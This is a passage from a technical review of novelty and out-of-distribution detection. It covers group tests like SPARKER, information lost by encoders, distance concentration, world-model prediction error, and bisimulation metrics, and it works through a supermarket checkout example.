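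Grosso and colleagues tested SPARKER on gravitational-wave signals with 4 features, particle jets with 128, lines of text with 384, and butterfly and ImageNet photographs with 1,000. They measured its power, which is how often it flags a dataset containing anomalies when its false-alarm rate on normal datasets is 5%. When striped textures made up 1% of a set of ImageNet photographs, SPARKER's power was 46%, while the baselines designed for out-of-distribution inputs stayed below 20%. The team chose stripes because the classifier labels them confidently, which makes them hard to detect for methods that rely on its confidence. Each power estimate comes from 100 repetitions and is uncertain by about five percentage points.

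Another test mixed lines written by a language model into lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. When 50 of the 1,000 lines in a sample came from the model, SPARKER detected their presence almost every time, with at least five times the power of the baselines, which included average likelihood and typicality.

A power of 46% means that the test flagged 46 of 100 datasets that contained striped images, not that it found 46% of the striped images. The Dante experiment illustrates the difference between judging a group and judging one input. Many of the generated lines began with "E come quei che" ("and like those who"), a phrase that Dante also uses. One such line is unremarkable, and only the excess of them shows that some of the lines are not Dante's.

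A test of this kind could compare a day's photographs from the checkout with those from an ordinary day. It might detect that 1% of them show a new variety of pear, even if each pear resembles a familiar one. But it would also flag a day when the shop sold unusually many Granny Smiths, and it would almost certainly miss a single dragon fruit. In the framework's terms, the state being tested here is the whole day's collection, including how often each thing occurs.

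SPARKER can also score individual inputs, by converting $f(x)$ to a number between 0 and 1. In the stripes experiment, a threshold of 0.95 selected 92.5% of the striped images and 1.1% of the normal ones. If 1% of the images are striped, more than half of those selected are normal. The model is fitted to the dataset that contains the anomalies, so the score is available only after enough of them have arrived to form a group.

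## What can no distance recover from a learned representation?

Distances, densities and likelihood ratios all start from the feature vector, so none of them can use information that the encoder has left out of it. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two photographs and $s$ any novelty score computed from feature vectors. A function returns one value for one input, so

$$\varphi(x_1)=\varphi(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s(\varphi(x_1)) = s(\varphi(x_2)),$$

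and at any threshold either both photographs count as novel or neither does.

If the photograph of the first dragon fruit gets the same vector as a photograph of a beetroot on record, the checkout has to treat it like a second copy of the beetroot's photograph. The proof covers metrics, non-metric functions, scores that depend on the whole record, and a classifier's outputs, which are functions of the same vector.

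Vectors that are nearly equal get nearly equal scores from many functions. For Euclidean distance to the nearest stored vector, the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big|\min_i \lVert z_i - z\rVert - \min_i \lVert z_i - z'\rVert\Big| \le \lVert z - z'\rVert ,$$

so two vectors 0.01 apart get scores at most 0.01 apart. A score that rescales the features can magnify the gap. If normal inputs vary by only 0.001 in that direction, a Mahalanobis distance treats 0.01 as ten standard deviations. Near-equality therefore hides a novelty only where normal inputs vary about as much as the novelty does.

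The same reasoning limits detection rates. Let $P_z$ and $Q_z$ be the distributions of normal and novel feature vectors, and let $A$ be the set of vectors that a detector flags. Then

$$Q_z(A) - P_z(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_z, Q_z),$$

where the *total variation* TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. If it is 0.3, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% catches at most 35% of novelties. Encoding can lower the total variation, even to zero, but cannot raise it.

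This resembles the framework's imperceptible novelty, but here the encoder loses the information. The camera never recorded the colour of the blood orange's flesh, so detecting it requires another sensor. The camera did record the dragon fruit's skin, but the encoder discarded it, so the checkout only needs another encoder. Because the encoder is part of the agent, a suitable dissimilarity function on photographs would still make the dragon fruit an observation novelty, which the checkout ignores. If someone defines $D_o$ through the encoder, the dragon fruit no longer counts as an observation novelty. If the manufacturer built the encoder into the camera, so that the checkout received only vectors, the encoder would belong to the perceptual operator and the novelty would be imperceptible.

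### Why classifiers discard information

A classifier needs only the features that separate its known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs, a novel class. Because training had not rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, the dogs' feature vectors almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

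Researchers call this overlap *feature collapse*. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that accuracy doesn't reveal it. Two networks can classify the known classes equally well but differ in how far their features collapse.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason. They split an image into class features $x_y$ and independent domain features $x_d$, which show what kind of image it is, for example a microscope slide of colon tissue. They model training as minimising

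$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), $z$ the feature vector and $y$ the label. If all training images come from one domain, keeping the domain features raises the first term and does nothing for the second. At the minimum, then, $I(x_d;z)=0$, and the vector no longer shows whether the image is a tissue slide at all.

Real networks only partly reach that minimum. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of several single-domain datasets and tested it on images from other domains, including handwritten digits. The average miss rate was 38.9% when the score was the classifier's highest predicted probability, and 25.8% when it was nearest-neighbour distance in the networks' features. Features with no information about the domain would have given a miss rate of about 95%. The networks' features therefore retained much of that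 information, and some of the failures came from the score rather than the encoder.

### Missing familiar features

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) presents Dietterich and Guyer's *familiarity hypothesis* about how classifiers detect new categories. Under this hypothesis, a network responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. It would detect an elephant as novel because the elephant's head does not activate the features for known animals, and the trunk and tusks would play no part.

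Dietterich and Guyer tested this on a common novelty score. For each known class, a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, called a *logit*, and an image counts as novel if its highest logit is low. They trained a network on eight kinds of object and kept seven others as novelties. To find out which features respond to the object itself, they blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which features became weaker. They then split the highest logits of 857 novel images into the contributions of different features. Nearly all the variation came from features that normally indicate that something is present on a known object, and novel objects activated fewer of these features.

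If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC, from 0.671 to 0.540. Adding a new feature to a familiar object should cause the opposite error. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings, which a classifier would still label an elephant because its elephant score doesn't use wings. In Tversky's formula, such a detector counts the features that only the familiar object has and gives no weight to those that only the new one has. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a related "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently mistake a new category for a similar known one.

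Distances did worse than logits in these experiments. With 80 known and 20 novel categories of small photographs, a nearest-neighbour method reached an AUROC of 0.44, compared with 0.72 for the highest logit. Distances work far better with many of the ImageNet encoders that Müller and Hein tested, but they can fail even when the features are good. In another of the experiments, Dietterich and Guyer added 80 extra categories to the training alongside ten known ones. The AUROC of the highest logit rose from 0.757 to 0.886, while the Mahalanobis score on the improved features reached only 0.588.

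### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the score will tell a user whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature distances measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and classifier outputs indicate how uncertain the network's choice among known labels is. That uncertainty can be high for an ambiguous photograph of two familiar objects, while a network that was never trained on dogs can classify a dog as a truck with high confidence.

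To measure how much of the error comes from the encoder, one study trained a linear classifier on feature vectors labelled as normal or novel. Real detectors don't have such labels, so the study calls this classifier an oracle and treats its remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside ImageNet's usual thousand, the oracle's error (one minus the AUROC) was over 5% even with the largest DINOv2 encoder.

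"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. The vectors may still differ, so the result does not show that the information is gone.

Much of the rest of the error came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used both normal and novel images to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best. On four ImageNet networks, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the kind of novel image. With one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and plants. A user with only normal data therefore has no way to choose which directions to keep.

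*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) offers a partial reply by tracing one failure to a mistake in a test. A detector for scanned documents had scored an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance. The test treated the memos as novel, but the network had trained on them and the detector's record of normal documents included them, so calling them familiar was correct under the framework's definition. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC was 0.911.

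The corrected tests still support Li and colleagues' main point. The detector describes each input by 77 numbers, which record how its feature vector changes when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings without the mistake, a linear classifier with access to the labels separated normal from novel inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted to normal data alone matched it. The 77 numbers contained the information needed to tell normal from novel inputs, but the normal data did not indicate which differences separate the two.

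The framework defines observation novelty as dissimilarity to past observations, and checking whether features are far from those on record comes close to applying that definition. The objection that this check addresses the wrong question is therefore weaker for a user of the framework. Under the framework, a different source of inputs matters only if it produces dissimilar states. The evidence about lost and irrelevant features still applies, because it concerns whether feature distance is the right measure of dissimilarity.

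### Training encoders to preserve distances

One remedy is to forbid collapse during training. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which presents a method called SNGP, aims for an encoder that meets a *bi-Lipschitz* condition,

$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2) \le \lVert \varphi(x_1)-\varphi(x_2)\rVert \le L_2\, d(x_1,x_2), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2 .$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs from sharing a vector, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

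An earlier method, DUQ, from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), scores an input by its distance to the nearest class centre. During training, it penalises the network if its output responds too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input. SNGP and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) use *spectral normalization*, which limits how much each layer can stretch a vector. It suits networks built from residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ changes distances by a factor of at most $c<1$, then

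$$(1-c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \le \lVert (x_1+g(x_1))-(x_2+g(x_2))\rVert \le (1+c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert .$$

The factors multiply across blocks, so with $c=0.5$ and 16 blocks, the guarantee still allows a distance to shrink by a factor of 65,536. In practice, shrinkage that large is hard to distinguish from collapse.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the networks in common use. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that these networks contain layers that reduce the image's resolution, and that most researchers got better results when they let $c$ exceed 1. Its analysis supports a weaker claim, that under mild conditions residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs, which would preserve differences in the shape of a fruit better than differences in the texture of its skin.

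No continuous encoder from 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features can meet the lower bound for every possible image. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, at least one image other than plain grey has the same vector as its photographic negative. That image may look like static, though, and the bound could still hold for every photograph a checkout will ever take. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the two bounds into the design of the network, but their usefulness depends on how useful the distance $d$ is.

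Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) make the same point about $d$ in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. Spectral normalization corresponds to Euclidean distance between inputs, which for photographs is distance between pixel values. An encoder that preserved those distances would reproduce the measure it was meant to replace.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ, which had worked on CIFAR-10, failed to train reasonably well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network. It did train well enough after spectral normalization replaced the penalty and the settings were carefully tuned, but two competing methods trained more stably and gave better final results. Postels and colleagues found that methods in this family detect novel inputs well, but that their uncertainty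 estimates predicted the network's errors poorly as images became gradually more distorted. For some techniques, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to how well they detected novel inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, repeats the warning that reliability depends on the architecture and the training.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) goes further and argues that small Lipschitz constants make collapse worse. It cites a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small constant concentrate around their mean. The theorem alone is weak support for this claim, because halving every feature halves the constant and the spread of the normal vectors, but also halves their distance to the novel ones. A recalibrated threshold then classifies every input as before.

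### Self-supervised and very large encoders

Another remedy is to train without labels, so that training does not push the encoder to keep only what separates the known classes. SimCLR, for example, trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. But every training objective favors some features over others. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that if the features needed for the training objective are independent of those that define the classes, an encoder that keeps only the needed features retains no information about the classes, a failure they call *label blindness*.

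Their test trains on three quarters of the classes in a dataset and uses the remaining quarter as novelties. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Facial expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, highest probability | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

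SimCLR can match two copies of a portrait by the person's face and ignore the expression, which would explain why it scored near chance on expressions. CLIPN builds on an encoder that learned from captioned pictures. It did well on cars and food, whose names appear in such captions, but poorly on expressions. The SimCLR encoders were small and trained only on 64-by-64-pixel images, so their scores are weak evidence of what larger encoders can do.

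Scale does help. Dietterich expects an encoder trained on all available data to have the features needed to represent a new kind of vehicle and separate it from known ones, even if the training data included no vehicles of that kind. Barkley and colleagues' results with DINOv3 also suggest this. But a broadly trained encoder may lack fine distinctions. Yang, Kar and colleagues applied nearest-neighbour distance to a small DINOv2 encoder without further training. This method missed only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of those from new classes within the domain.

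They therefore use two encoders. The pretrained one rejects images from other domains, such as a photograph of the ceiling at a fruit checkout. The second, trained on the labelled classes, checks the remaining images for new classes, such as an unfamiliar fruit. With nearest neighbours in both stages and a ResNet-50 as the second encoder, the miss rate for other domains fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, but the rate for new classes stayed at about 64%.

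### The cost of keeping everything

Using the raw photograph as its own feature vector loses no information, but sensor noise then makes every photograph count as new. Li and colleagues conclude that novelty detection needs a coarse representation that keeps the attributes defining a novelty and ideally nothing else.

Their example is a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat. A density model that captures the breeds therefore rates any dog as far more unusual than any cat. A model that represented only "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting other animals.

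An ideal encoder would give two photographs the same vector exactly when the difference between them doesn't matter to the task. An encoder ideal for a checkout would therefore give the same vector to two photographs of fruit that differ only in the bruises a quality inspector looks for.

Making a network more sensitive to unfamiliar images can also make it worse at classification. Li and colleagues trained one classifier normally and another to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outside images. The second was better at detecting most kinds of new category, but its accuracy was more than 10% lower on altered or differently sourced images of familiar categories.

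### Distances in many dimensions

Even when an encoder keeps the relevant difference, hundreds of irrelevant features can obscure it in the distance. Suppose each of $D$ features is independent and standard normal. The squared distance between two vectors is then a sum of $D$ terms, each with mean 2, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{2D}$. Its standard deviation stays near 1 as $D$ grows. The table compares a new vector of length $\sqrt{D}$ with 10,000 stored ones.

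| Features | Average distance between two vectors | Standard deviation | Nearest stored vector | Farthest stored vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | about 0.02 | about 5 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 1.0 | about 3.3 | about 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 1.0 | about 41.5 | about 48 |

With 1,000 features, the farthest vector is only 16% farther away than the nearest, an effect called *distance concentration*. If a novelty shifts one feature by five standard deviations, which would be obvious from that feature alone, its typical distance to a stored vector rises only from 44.7 to 45.0, well within the normal spread. A novelty that shifts every feature by half a standard deviation raises the distance to 47.4, although no single feature would reveal it. High dimension therefore makes novelty harder to detect by distance when the relevant difference is confined to a few features, and easier when it is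 spread over many.

A related effect is *hubness*, where a few stored vectors are the nearest neighbours of many others. In the example, squared lengths average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. A stored vector with a squared length of 866 lies closer to the centre, and so slightly closer to everything. Because all distances are nearly equal, this small difference decides which vector is nearest. For 10,000 new vectors, each stored vector is the nearest neighbour once on average, but this one is the nearest dozens of times, and one of average length less than 0.1 times. At a checkout, a single photograph of an apple whose vector lies near the centre could make many unrelated items look familiar.

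New vectors near the centre cause a worse problem. A vector at the exact centre is about 31.6 from a typical stored one, much closer than normal vectors are to each other, so a nearest-neighbour threshold would classify it as familiar. Dietterich and Guyer found that training moves known classes away from the centre of the feature space and leaves most novel images near it. Dividing each vector by its length, as Sun and colleagues do, keeps short vectors from seeming familiar just because they are short.

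Learned features are usually far from independent, which weakens this effect. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If 20 independent numbers determine all 1,000 features through a rotation, the distances are the same as in the table's row for 20 features, where the farthest vector is about three times as far away as the nearest.

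Measured distances show far more contrast than they would if features were independent. Yang, Kar and colleagues used a pretrained encoder that produces 384 features. Vectors of length 1 pointing in random directions in that space would have squared distances of 2, give or take 0.1. The team set a distance threshold so that 99% of training images were no farther than that from their 50th-nearest neighbour. The threshold was about 0.47 for colon tissue, 1.08 for food and 1.78 for rocks, where outliers such as a marble countertop raised it. These figures only make sense as squared distances. They don't estimate intrinsic dimension, since vectors that all point roughly the same way would also be close together. But with colon tissue as the normal data, almost every image from another domain was farther away than the tissue images were from each other, which could not happen if all distances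 were nearly equal.

Li and colleagues got better results by keeping at most 256 directions, which suggests that many of the directions they dropped added mostly noise. But a low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee good detection. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks needed very few directions to separate its three classes, and none of them separated dogs from cats.

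## Can an agent's learned world model supply the dissimilarity?

Even a lossless encoder describes one image at a time, and some changes don't show in any single image. Suppose an agent in a small grid world has learned to open a door with a key, and then the key stops working. When the agent tries the key, the images before and after both show it holding the key in front of a closed door. Both images are already on record, so each has a nearest-neighbour distance of zero. Only the sequence of image, action and next image is new.

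The CartPole calculation dealt with such changes by comparing what happens next in two simulated worlds. For camera images, the natural replacement for the simulator is a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict the next observation, or its encoding, from past observations and actions. Let $z_t$ be the feature vector of the image at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $f$ the network. The novelty score is then the prediction error

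$$s_t = d\big(f(z_t,a_t),\,z_{t+1}\big).$$

The formula has no minimum over the record, because training has already condensed the record into the network's weights.

### The model's own errors

An exact simulator predicts the familiar world without error, but a learned model has errors, and these can hide a change. Suppose a robot arm moves 10 millimetres per command and the model has wrongly learned 9. If a worn motor then reduces the movement to 9 millimetres, the prediction error falls from 1 millimetre to 0, even though the arm is now faulty.

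In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen whenever motors stop doing exactly what the planner commands. The squared error contains the effect of the fault, the model's own bias, and further terms that can be negative. In their simulations, the squared error detected the weakest faults with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. Their method, ACTUS, keeps only the part of the error that such a fault could have caused, and it beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21 except where every score did well. On a real arm whose base joint was off by 10 degrees, an error the joint sensors did not register, ACTUS used the wrist camera to estimate the offset at 10.1 degrees. But the user has to specify the family of faults in advance, here mainly rotations and changes in strength. For other faults, ACTUS uses the error that this family doesn't explain.

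Averaging prediction errors can also hide a change. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) average a world model's prediction error over 15 future steps and all variables. They treat an average more than three standard deviations from its running mean as a change. The average error surged when they moved a driving program from simulation to a real model car. When they then put socks on the car's rear wheels, the average error hardly rose, even though the car sometimes spun out in corners and earned about 20% less reward. The error for angular velocity alone had a clear peak.

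*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests V-JEPA2, a general-purpose video model, on rendered clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball either stops at platform height or falls further. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening. The model's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both cases, so when the platform was solid, the impossible event of falling through it had the lower error. An error threshold fitted on separate clips flagged about 69% of the clips that obeyed physics. The rendered scenes may have been unfamiliar to the model even when they obeyed physics, so an agent's model of its own surroundings could do better. In the same study, wrong actions raised the prediction error of all three action-conditioned models tested.

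### Comparing four guesses about the present

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, try to do without a hand-set threshold. Their main world model is DreamerV2, which summarises past observations and actions in a history $h_t$ and describes the present by a latent state $z_t$. The model gives a probability distribution over latent states. By withholding the current image $x_t$, or by replacing the history with an empty one, $h_0$, the team obtains four distributions:

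- $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, from history and image, which is the best informed;
- $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, from history alone, which is the prediction made before the image arrives;
- $p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)$, from the image alone;
- $p(z_t \mid h_0)$, from neither.

Let $K_h$, $K_x$ and $K_0$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the first distribution from the second, third and fourth. The agent reports a novelty whenever the following inequality fails:

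$$K_h \le K_0 - K_x .$$

The left side is the usual measure of surprise, how much the image changed the prediction. The right side measures how much closer the prediction comes to the best-informed distribution when it uses the image alone than when it uses no information. Training pushes $K_h$ towards zero, so in the familiar world the left side should be smaller. If an image is so strange that using it alone gives a worse prediction than using no information, the right side is negative. The agent then always reports a novelty, because the left side is a divergence and cannot be negative.

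In this example, the latent state has a single yes-or-no variable for whether the door is open. The table gives made-up probabilities of "open" and the resulting divergences.

| Outcome | History and image | History alone | Image alone | Neither | $K_h$ | $K_0 - K_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Door stays shut | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.22 | 0.61 |

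The inequality holds when the door opens and fails when it stays shut, even though a shut door is a familiar sight.

The team trained agents on images from a grid world, four Atari games and four simulated bodies, then changed something during testing and ran 300 episodes. They compared their method with two others. RIQN uses five networks to predict the next observation and accumulates their errors over time. PP-MARE, the team's own simpler variant, decodes the latent state into an image before and after the model receives the real image, then compares the two decoded images pixel by pixel. Both methods need thresholds, which the team tuned.

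The inequality's false positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's was 17% to 43% in the Atari games and 52% in the grid world. The next table gives the AUROC and the average delay in steps for some of the changes.

| Change | Inequality | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: movements reversed | 0.99 / under 0.1 | 0.96 / 0.1 | 0.89 / 2.3 |
| Freeway: cars invisible | 0.99 / under 0.1 | 0.99 / 2.3 | 0.94 / 2.9 |
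| Seaquest: gravity grows | 0.95 / 46 | 0.88 / 24 | 0.39 / 157 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 0.71 / 53 | 0.61 / 23 | 0.51 / 348 |
| Walker: much more friction | 0.99 / 5.9 | 0.96 / 2.0 | 0.72 / 14 |
| Quadruped: much more joint damping | 0.51 / 113 | 0.42 / 53 | 0.49 / 103 |

The method detected reversed movements almost at once, which comparing single frames could not have done reliably. But it performed at chance on the change to the quadruped's joints, which is also a change in physics. In the last four rows, it took longer to detect the change than PP-MARE, which had the advantage of a tuned threshold.

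The AUROC figures show that surprise is often a good score, but they don't test the inequality, because they depend only on its left side. Only the false positive rates and delays bear on whether the right side is a good threshold.

### Does the inequality remove the threshold?

Zollicoffer and colleagues derive a guarantee for the inequality by assuming that $K_h$ is exactly zero and that the network has learned the true distributions. The guarantee then requires only that the image is informative on average. But $K_h$ is zero only if the history already determines everything the image could add, which it never does when chance is involved.

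Suppose a normal game drops a ball to the left or right at random. The history then predicts the drop no better than a blank history does, so $K_h$ equals $K_0$. Whenever $K_x$ is above zero, the inequality fails, and the agent would report a novelty at every drop. For example, if the probability given history alone is 0.50 and the other probabilities are those in the first table, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.61.

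This rarely happened in the experiments, probably because a real latent state has many variables. DreamerV2 has 32, and their divergences add up. Each predictable variable leaves some slack between the two sides of the inequality, and the total can offset a violation caused by one random variable, but it can also offset one caused by a novelty. In the door example, the slack is 0.54 when the door opens, and the inequality fails by 1.61 when the door stays shut. If the other 31 variables all behaved like a door that opens as expected, they would contribute about 16.8 of slack, and the broken door would go unreported. A change that disrupts many variables at once is much easier to detect.

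The method therefore has a threshold, $K_0 - K_x$, which is set by training and changes from step to step. It depends on how far the present scene is from what the model predicts with no information, which is not particularly related to how large a change must be to matter. The user also cannot choose a false positive rate, as they could by using a quantile of $K_h$ from normal episodes as the threshold. When the history is empty, as at the start of an episode, both sides are equal, so no image can trigger an alarm, however strange it is.

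Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a metric, so the inequality may fail for reasons unrelated to novelty. The method also flags parts of the old world as novel if the agent never explored them. In one test the team disabled the goal, but the agent often flagged the unfamiliar view from the far side of the door instead. Accuracy was 0.49, and rose to 0.91 when the team trained the agent from both sides. By the framework's definition, though, a view missing from the record may well be novel. A version for a transformer-based world model was weaker on Freeway, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.88. Diffusion models that generate images directly have no suitable latent state, so the team used PP-MARE for them, which again requires a hand-set threshold.

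### Novelty as a cost in planning

A planner can use a novelty score without ever deciding whether something is novel. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add the score to the cost of a plan, so that a robot prefers plans whose predicted states resemble its training data. Their world model encodes images with DINOv2 and predicts the feature vectors that a series of actions would produce. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct feature vectors from the same training images. It should reconstruct unfamiliar vectors poorly, so the reconstruction error $L_r$ serves as the novelty score. The total cost of a plan is

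$$L = L_g + w \sum_i L_r(z_i),$$

where $L_g$ is the difference between the last predicted state and the goal, and $w$ is a weight. The planner samples many plans, keeps the cheapest, samples new ones around them and repeats.

Suppose plan A ends at a distance of 1.0 from the goal and its five states have errors of 0.2 each, while plan B ends at a distance of 0.8 and its five states have errors of 0.6 each. With a weight of 0.25 on the summed errors, the costs are 1.25 and 1.55, and the planner chooses A. With a weight of 0.05, they are 1.05 and 0.95, and it chooses B. The weight determines how much novelty the planner accepts, which is much of what a threshold does.

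The experiments used simulated grains, rope and cloth, with deliberately little training data. The table shows how much each weight changed the final distance from the goal arrangement compared with a weight of zero, averaged over five scenes. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Material | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.375 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | +8% | −7% | −6% | −1% |
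| Rope | −27% | −18% | −16% | −7% |
| Cloth | −20% | −42% | −11% | −34% |

The weight that worked best for rope gave worse results on grains than using no novelty term. The cloth results rise and fall erratically as the weight changes, which suggests a lot of noise. The paper's headline results use the best weight for each material. Jing and Boularias suggest that the right weight depends on the typical size of a given world model's reconstruction errors.

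This score can't detect the broken door either. The autoencoder reconstructs one state at a time, and the states come from the world model's predictions, in which the door still opens.

### Bisimulation metrics

Prediction error leaves open how to compare the predicted state with the actual one. A *bisimulation metric* compares states by their consequences. Two states are close if they bring similar rewards and lead to next states that are themselves close. For rewards $R$, next-state probabilities $P$ and a constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

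$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s,a)-R(s',a)\big| + c\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big].$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance $d$ between the two states. The definition refers to itself, but it has exactly one solution, and applying the formula repeatedly converges to it from any starting distances.

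A simpler version follows one fixed policy $\pi$ instead of taking the worst case over actions:

$$d_\pi(s,s') = |r_s - r_{s'}| + \gamma\, W_{d_\pi}(P_s, P_{s'}),$$

where $r_s$ is the expected reward in $s$, $P_s$ the distribution of the next state and $\gamma$ a discount for later rewards. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, use a two-state problem that is small enough to solve by hand. State $x$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. State $y$ gives nothing and never ends. To turn the next-state distribution of $x$ into that of $y$, half the probability has to move from $x$ to $y$, at a cost of $d/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

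$$d = 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{d}{2}, \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.82 .$$

Starting from 0, repeated application gives 1, 1.45, 1.65 and so on. The expected discounted reward from $x$ is also 1.82, and from $y$ it is 0. In general, the distance under a policy is never smaller than the difference in expected discounted reward under that policy, so states that differ greatly in value can't be close.

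This is the most principled task-dependent dissimilarity so far. In CartPole, the prediction-based measure gave similar scores to a stronger push, which was harmless, and a sideways force, which was harmful. If the state includes the forces, $d_\pi$ distinguishes the two cases. It is zero between two states from which the agent keeps the pole up forever, and positive if the pole falls from only one of them.

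In the supermarket checkout example, suppose the reward is 1 for charging the right price and 0 otherwise, and the charge doesn't affect which fruit comes next. The worst-case metric then puts fruits with the same price at distance 0 and all others at distance $1-c$. These are the distances the shop wants, but computing them for a dragon fruit requires knowing its price. The policy-based version avoids the maximum, but a checkout that always charges correctly earns 1 on every fruit, so all distances are zero.

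### Learning the metric from images

Computing the metric exactly is infeasible for images because the number of operations grows with the fifth power of the number of states. Even a thousand states would require on the order of $10^{15}$ operations per action and round. Researchers therefore train an encoder whose distances approximate the metric.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced *Deep Bisimulation for Control*. It draws pairs of recorded transitions and minimises

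$$\Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i, \hat P_j)\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat P_i$ is a learned Gaussian prediction of the next feature vector, for which the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ has a simple formula. The encoder deliberately discards whatever has no bearing on reward, such as clouds above a motorway. It coped much better than rival encoders when the team replaced the background of control tasks with unrelated videos.

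MICo draws the two next states independently and takes their average distance, instead of searching for the way to move probability that minimizes that average. This lowers the computation to the fourth power of the number of states and lets an agent learn the distance from samples. However, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. In the two-state problem, $x$ is still 1.82 from $y$, but it is also 1.06 from itself. If both states were on record and the threshold were 1, the framework's definition would classify every return to $x$ as novel. Castro and colleagues also define a reduced distance that subtracts half of each state's distance to itself. Under this distance, $x$ is 0 from itself and 1.29 from $y$, which is less than the difference in value.

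The learned metrics have other known weaknesses. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, show that the feature vectors can grow without limit during training and that errors in the learned predictions distort the metric. The most serious problem for novelty detection is that rare rewards make the metric collapse. No two states can be further apart than

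$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{i,j}|r_i - r_j| ,$$

so while an agent has found no reward, every distance is zero and nothing can be novel. Their remedies include limiting the length of the vectors and rewarding the agent for experiences that its model predicts badly.

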